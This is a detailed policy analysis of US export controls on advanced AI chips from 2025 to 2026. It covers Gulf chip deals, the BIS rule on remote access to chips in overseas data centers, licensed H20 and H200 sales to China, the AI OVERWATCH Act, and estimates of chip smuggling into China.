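President Trump visited the Gulf states in the same week as the announcement, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) presented plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE.

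In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each GB300 counts as one B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, each company could buy about 1.9 billion TPP, 2.4 times the default allocation for a country under the AI Diffusion Rule.

These agreements let American officials ask for something specific in return, such as investment in the United States or limits on Chinese involvement. But most of the terms are not public, so a country outside the deals cannot tell what it would have to offer. The agreements also depend on individual licenses, which a later administration could refuse to renew.

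The November 2026 rule may have added part of the Emirati arrangement to the regulations. Holland & Knight describes a license requirement for the UAE with an exception for preapproved entities, although BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the UAE. The UAE was already in Group D:4, whose members needed licenses, so the exception is probably more important than the requirement.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad

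No public estimate of the total is reliable. Individual cases show that the practice began soon after the first controls and later grew very large.

In 2023, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company that could not buy A100s, was renting them through third parties. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* pointed out that a long-term rental is effectively good enough for training. Imports of advanced AI chips to Southeast Asia then surged. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which attributes much of this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers.

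In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, equal by TPP to about 5,200 H100s. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equal to about 82,000 H100s, or five times the number Meta used for Llama 3.1. If ByteDance carried out the plan, it gained more computing power from this one project than most countries would have received under the AI Diffusion Rule's default allocation.

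A total based on such reports would miss private contracts and include plans that may have fallen through. Trade figures are not much better, because companies often book a sale in one country and send the chips to another. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Even an accurate count of the chips in Malaysia would not show how many of them Chinese companies were renting.

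### The 12 million TPP threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because of a recent executive order. Its new section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the exporter knows that the center gives or will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved).

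An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, close to the 750 in press reports. The National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
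| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data center just below the threshold would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B, at the efficiency assumed earlier for that model. The limit is less restrictive for smaller projects. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same data center could supply those hours in about five months.

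WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP would have. However, that allowance limited what a customer could import in a year without a license, while the new threshold limits the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use at one time.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies exceed the threshold together. BIS does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of five providers. It would have trouble using all 3,500 for one training run, but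 could easily use them to serve finished models.

### An older control with a 50 percent test

Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, requires a license for chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS also announced that it now interprets that phrase to include a remote customer that uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

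The two tests cover different arrangements. Suppose a data center in Jakarta has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. The 600 chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 60 percent of the center's computing power. If a center with 10,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the rented chips make up well below 50 percent of its computing power, but their combined TPP of about 15.8 million exceeds the threshold.

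BIS claims that the 50 percent test is a clarification and that section 744.23 "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that the Chinese company receives itself. An exporter may therefore have broken the law in 2024 by selling chips to a data center whose main customer was Chinese, even though many lawyers thought such sales were legal. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose this voluntarily. The National Law Review mocks BIS for claiming that the ban had existed all along, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past deployments contestable. BIS has a textual argument, since "for" is broader than "to", but it is a weak basis for punishing anyone because BIS had not explained this reading while companies were openly building data centers for Chinese customers.

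### Chips that are already installed

Section 744.24 also applies after delivery. For example, if a data center in Johor imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve Malaysian banks and now rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country, which the EAR regulate. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. Sellers that ship without a license must warn their customers about this requirement.

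Data centers that provided this much computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift. BIS may have chosen this threat because it can carry it out without winning a case against a foreign company. The threat gives operators a strong reason to comply if they plan to buy more Nvidia chips, but a much weaker one if they are content with the chips they have.

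### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller must obtain customer records from a data center that show whether people or companies from Macau or D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the seller ships without resolving gaps in that information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

Data centers must also check whom their customers are working for. According to Holland & Knight, a license can be necessary when a customer from an unrestricted country trains or provides models for a Chinese company. An example would be a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Beijing firm. The data center could have trouble discovering this, since cloud providers often promise not to look at what their customers run.

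BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no license exceptions unless it says otherwise. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centers.

The requirement does not cover computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", if someone files a report with BIS. These systems choose which products, videos or posts to show a user, so the exclusion helps Chinese online retailers and social media companies with customers abroad. BIS says that recommender systems do not pose the same security threat. It limits the exclusion to systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest content, and leaves out anything that generates new content. A company that also trains a language model on the same chips would not qualify. However, the same hardware can do both, so BIS would have to rely on the company's report or find a way to monitor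 the workload.

### Licenses and monthly reports for five countries

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how much computing power Chinese companies rent there, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Reviewers will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and further license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

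Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must report to BIS by the first business day of each month on the previous month's shipments. The reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the date. They will give BIS a regular count, which it previously lacked, of chips going to American-owned data centers in the five countries.

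The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each build a data center in Johor, only the Malaysian company's suppliers need a license based on the destination. Both would need a license to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects months of delay for new projects at companies with Chinese links. He told CNA that lenders hold back when a borrower can't say when its chips will arrive (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). The rule also affects buyers, such as research institutes and telecom companies, that want their own chips for reasons unrelated to China.

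Governments in the region have responded cautiously. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the United States check chips in the country. Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators to comply.

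### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS first advised in January 2009 that the EAR do not cover rented computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents capacity sends data and instructions and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

Members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act to fill this gap. The act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on January 12, 2026. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate has not passed it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the act, apparently because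 it thought it needed the power. Opponents of the rule will certainly cite that support as evidence that BIS lacks the power, though an agency can ask for clearer authority without admitting that it has none.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and ties each new duty to the chips themselves. This position is strong for new shipments because export law has long restricted sales according to how the buyer will use the goods, and that use includes which customers the buyer rents the chips to.

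The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. BIS relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. A data center operator could answer that its use of the chips has not changed, because it still sells computing capacity. It could add that if renting out a chip transfers it to a new user, BIS's 2009 advice was wrong, yet BIS has not withdrawn that advice for cloud computing in general.

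The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The unusual authorship does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it, but it may help explain the drafting errors that analysts described to The Straits Times in *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

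A court may never decide the question. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the procedures that other agencies must follow, including the usual form of judicial review, and the Commerce Department cited ECRA when it issued the rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, which would help the challenger. But the companies with the most to gain from a lawsuit also depend on BIS for licenses. No lawsuit had drawn public attention by early December 2026. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

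The focus on exports also leaves a large gap, because the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in a Virginia data center. American officials can at least obtain records from a domestic provider more easily than from one in Johor. Even so, the rule may move some Chinese demand to the United States rather than reduce it. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by regulating access itself. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

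## Licensed sales of older chips to China

While Chinese companies rented chips abroad, the United States began licensing sales of weaker or older chips directly to them. It licensed Nvidia's H20 in the summer of 2025 and the much faster H200 in 2026. By May 2026 BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Few appear to have reached the mainland, largely because Beijing would not let them in, and Nvidia stopped shipping altogether in November.

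### The H20 and the 15 percent agreement

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to export it to China. Few customers elsewhere wanted a chip this slow, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, came under the same requirement.

The administration reversed itself three months later and promised both companies licenses. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued that if China isn't buying American chips, it is developing its own, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wanted officials to compare the H20 with the best chip China could make in quantity, rather than with the best American chips. The H20 was weak next to the American chips but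 well ahead of the Chinese one, especially in memory. He proposed a limit that would stay just above China's own capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025).

In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the government to receive at least 15 percent but had not published a regulation to collect it. Some members of Congress also worried that Trump was negotiating the terms of export controls with China itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

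Demand soon mattered more than collection. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so even before the H200 was on offer, a US license had not been enough to ensure substantial sales.

### The H200 and the conditions for a license

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

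The January 2026 rule turned the announcement into a licensing policy. If Nvidia wants to sell H200s to Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, it must apply for a license and show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. It must also show that Tencent has export compliance procedures, including screening of Tencent's own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The sale also counts toward the cap, which is half of Nvidia's American H200 shipments.

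If the reviewing agencies approve, Nvidia brings the chips from Asia to the United States, pays a 25 percent tariff, has them tested and sends them to China. Tencent then needs the Chinese government's permission to import them.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. BIS can count shipments from Nvidia's records, and a laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves. The supply condition is harder to check because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production processes. Capacity that Nvidia uses for China might have gone to newer chips for American buyers, even if no American buyer wanted an H200. BIS relies largely on what the companies report about Tencent's screening of its customers.

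### Why the payment became an import tariff

The 25 percent charge is legally a customs duty on chips entering the United States, though press reports often describe it as a share of Nvidia's revenue. Trump imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons.

A direct charge would have conflicted with ECRA, the statute that authorizes the licenses, which bars any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license". The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbor tax on exported cargo, because the tax depended on the cargo's value rather than on the services exporters used.

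The 15 percent share of H20 revenue was hard to reconcile with ECRA, since the companies agreed to pay it to get licenses. The constitutional objection was less certain because an H20 could go from a factory in Asia to China without entering an American state.

An import duty avoids both bans, at least in form, because customs officers collect it from the importer on goods entering the country, whether or not anyone has applied for a license. The testing condition ensures that there is an import to tax, since companies would otherwise have no reason to ship H200s from Taiwan to China through the United States.

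Critics can argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax. It exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will soon be re-exported. In a January 2026 letter published by Rep. Amo's office, *Congressional letter on Nvidia AI chips*, members of Congress called the planned collection "likely illegal" because of ECRA's ban on fees. They added that it gives the government a financial reason to approve more chips than national security would justify.

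Their legal argument is stronger against the H20 agreement than against the tariff, which rests on a separate statute. A court would have to decide whether the tariff's form or its purpose matters more. As with the remote access rule, a lawsuit is unlikely because the companies depend on BIS for licenses. The objection about incentives does not depend on how a court would rule, because the government collects the same money from each H200 sold to China however the payment is classified.

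Other lawmakers objected to the licenses themselves. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to ECRA's stated policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential (Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*). That policy guides BIS but lets the agency judge what counts as significant, so the policy is a better basis for congressional oversight than for a lawsuit.

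### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. ECRA allows an exception if the responsible congressional committee determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used the exception on November 19, 2026, to release Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China from December 2025 through May 11, 2026.

BIS had approved 21 applications in that period, for a total of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh (2026). The two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, broke down the figures for four well-known buyers:

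| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |
| All others | about 2.25 million | about 608,000 | Varies |

The approved chips have at least the computing power of 880,000 H100s, 55 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. BIS rejected or had not yet granted about three quarters of what the companies requested. It approved only 8 percent of Alibaba's request, though a buyer that expects cuts has a reason to request more than it needs.

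Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon links to China's military. He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. Of the four companies, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list throughout the period. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June, after BIS had approved their chips. The list does not in itself prohibit exports.

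The timing is a fair defense of any license BIS granted before February. It is a weak defense of later approvals, because by then BIS knew what the Pentagon thought of these companies, and it is no defense for Tencent, which received more chips than the other three combined. The Commerce Department replied that its approvals followed the January rule, which requires applicants to meet significant security conditions (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*).

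### Where the deliveries stopped

Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, which meant 75,000 H200s. But as of May, neither Tencent nor any of the roughly ten companies with permission to buy H200s had received one. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

The delay was on the Chinese side, because Beijing wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors and required them to get approval for each import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let Tencent and ByteDance take their first deliveries in August. Most of each company's US allowance, which James understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s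 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express (2026).

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and much less in the quarter before. Hopper products include chips other than the H200, so $2.4 billion would pay for at most 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong before it could count them as sold, or the figure may include orders it had not yet shipped. The revenue is the better guide to what customers bought.

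On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times. Five days earlier Jensen Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had resigned as chief executive in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for suspected smuggling.

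The halt does not seem to have been a change in US licensing policy. Three days after Kress's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for further limits on sales of Nvidia's older chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, but in early December it was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

### The case for selling

Supporters expected the sales to earn money, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and reduce demand for Huawei's chips. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

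The Chinese sales mattered little to Nvidia financially. They brought in $2.4 billion, about 2.2 percent of its data center revenue that quarter, and its total revenue had doubled in a year. Senator John Fetterman had asked in December 2025, "Do they really need more sales?" (Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*). The government's tariff income from the same sales would have been at most about $600 million, if the declared import value equaled the sale price. Full delivery of the approved chips would have brought the companies perhaps $26 billion at $30,000 a chip, so the revenue argument failed mainly because most of those chips weren't delivered.

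A more serious argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Developers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time. A Chinese company that keeps buying Nvidia chips has less reason to switch, and Huawei loses both the revenue and the help of engineers who would find faults in its software. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia when they had the choice.

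But Beijing decided how many chips the companies could import, and it was trying to reduce the dependence that Washington hoped to preserve. It kept demand for domestic chips high by restricting imports, whereas Hassett had argued as if China were a single buyer that would stop developing chips if it could import them. Requiring Tencent to keep most of its H200s abroad had a similar effect on demand, since Tencent gained computing power there but still needed chips for its data centers at home.

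Supporters could reasonably blame the United States for part of this. It had allowed sales of the H20, stopped them and allowed them again within four months, which gave Beijing good grounds to doubt the supply. A steadier policy might have kept more Chinese customers, but Washington would have given up the ability to cut them off, which is what makes their dependence useful.

Moolenaar also disputed that Huawei was catching up. Trump had reportedly allowed H200 sales partly because of Huawei's progress. In a December 2025 letter responding to those reports, Moolenaar argued that this progress came from a chip with parts Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that Huawei's next chip would probably be worse (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If he was right, Huawei's progress was a weaker reason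 to allow the sales.

### The case against selling

Opponents' most direct argument is that more chips mean more AI. Moolenaar wrote that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, would drive progress. Even the small deliveries of 2026 were useful by this measure. In less than 12 days, 10,000 H200s could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, and they could repeat Meta's training of Llama 3.1 in about four months. The full 880,000 would have added far more computing power. American officials would have permitted those sales, and Beijing's refusal did more to prevent them than the conditions in the January rule did.

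Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The same chip can run a shopping assistant or analyze satellite images, and a company with mostly civilian customers can also work for the army. No public evidence shows that a licensed H200 has been used for Chinese military work, but few chips arrived and outsiders could hardly observe such use.

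Checking how chips were used was already difficult before the H200. In 2025 Moolenaar cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He argued that the cluster needed for this was probably large enough to count as a supercomputer under the EAR, which restrict chips for that use even when the chips are below the thresholds. BIS could not have learned this from the H20's specifications or Nvidia's sales records.

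The 2026 license records give opponents stronger evidence, though it concerns vetting rather than diversion. According to the House committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". But New York Times reporters found that two installers named in Nvidia's applications, New Matrix and Maginfra, had empty offices at their listed addresses. Installers assemble or set up the servers, so they handle the chips before the final customer does. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) recounts that the reporters also connected Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the US blacklist.

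In April 2026 Nvidia also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The Times traced Lettall's ownership to a Chinese group that also owns most of a company that makes missile and radar components. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not.

BIS had listed empty offices as a warning sign in guidance to exporters in May 2025, although an empty office does not prove that anyone intended to divert chips, and some companies work at another site. If reporters could find these problems from outside, BIS could learn very little about the buyer from a "low" rating on the application form. Nvidia replied that officials took more than half a year over the licenses and attached strict conditions. This does not address the problem, because the conditions also depend on the parties that nobody had checked properly.

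### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the year-end defense bill

Congress has tried to put rules on chip sales into the annual defense authorization bill because presidents rarely refuse to sign it. The first attempt, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies the right to buy advanced chips before sellers could send them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the defense bill in late 2025. The supply condition in the January rule addressed the same worry about American supply, but it was weaker, and BIS could change it without Congress.

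Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes two performance thresholds for exports to countries of concern. Sellers would need a license to export chips above the lower threshold and could not export chips above the higher one at all. The ban would cover Blackwell chips. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill as a limit on the president's freedom to act.

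Under the bill as Mast introduced it, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale he supported. Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales and has never stopped one with it. The notice might matter more than the power to block licenses, because lawmakers would learn about a license to Tencent before BIS granted it rather than six months afterwards.

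In June, Mast also submitted an amendment on chip licensing to the House Rules Committee (2026), but the defense bill that the House passed had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Nvidia scandal revived the effort in November. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defense package, along with bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. He was the last leader whose agreement was needed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

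The House and Senate still had to pass the package, and the White House could press for changes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of the measures, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple would pass (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

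The length of the Blackwell ban has changed from draft to draft. It was at least two years in the January text, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a permanent ban in a November version, while Eastland reported at least 18 months in December. Trump has said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so a ban would mostly stop him or BIS from changing course. The ban would not cover the H200. Meeks had introduced a separate bill in December 2025 to prohibit H200 sales as well, but the committee had not taken up that bill when it approved Mast's.

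## Smuggling, enforcement and chip tracking

Chips also reach China without a license. Published estimates suggest that smugglers had brought in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Analysts use this unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, to add up different chips. The most detailed estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, depending mostly on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

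### How restricted chips reach China

US court papers and press investigations repeatedly describe a similar chain. A company outside China orders the chips and tells the seller that it will use them itself or install them for a local customer. Brokers then send the chips to China, often through a third country and with papers that mislabel them. The buyer may be a shell company or a real company that orders far more chips than it could use.

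Alan Hao Hsu's shell company in Texas was inactive for a decade until October 2024, when it began ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth in about seven months. More than $50 million of its funding came from companies and people with ties to China, according to the prosecutor quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu pleaded guilty in what the prosecutor called the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of the chips reached China.

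Smuggling seems to have grown after BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before then. By mid-2024, reporters at The Information, a technology news site, had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so vendors there can advertise. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces.

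### Estimating the total from cases and vendors

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with allegations of diversion, meaning that chips left the legitimate supply chain. The allegations Epoch AI collected from indictments and press reports cover about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of that computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may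 never have arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter:

- The alleged cases add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents.
- If three quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, about 191,000 remain.
- If 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, about 153,000 remain.
- If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it is 190,000.

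These figures are close to Epoch AI's diversion estimate, a median of 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The assumed detection rate therefore matters more than anything in the indictments, and there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch AI based its median rate of about 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible for large networks but less so for someone who makes one shipment and stops. Epoch AI also gives the upper end of the assumed detection rate as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

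The other calculation starts with resale in China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to account for buyers who import chips without a vendor. This produced a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because a few very large vendors could account for most of the market, and reporters might not have met them.

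Epoch AI averaged the two results, which made its final range narrower than either. That range probably understates the true uncertainty, because averaging helps only to the extent that the two calculations have different errors, and they share some evidence. Several cases appear in both, and chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

Earlier estimates gave similar but mostly lower numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the total for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). It roughly checked this against online sellers' claims about their stock, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it considered those claims unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS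 estimate to 2025.

| H100-equivalents | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The figures come from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were newer and faster. The estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about vendors.

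### Customs and procurement records

Customs records provide a way to check for smuggling without guessing how much of it is detected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have much less reason to mislead customs officers in China, where the chips are welcome, than in Malaysia.

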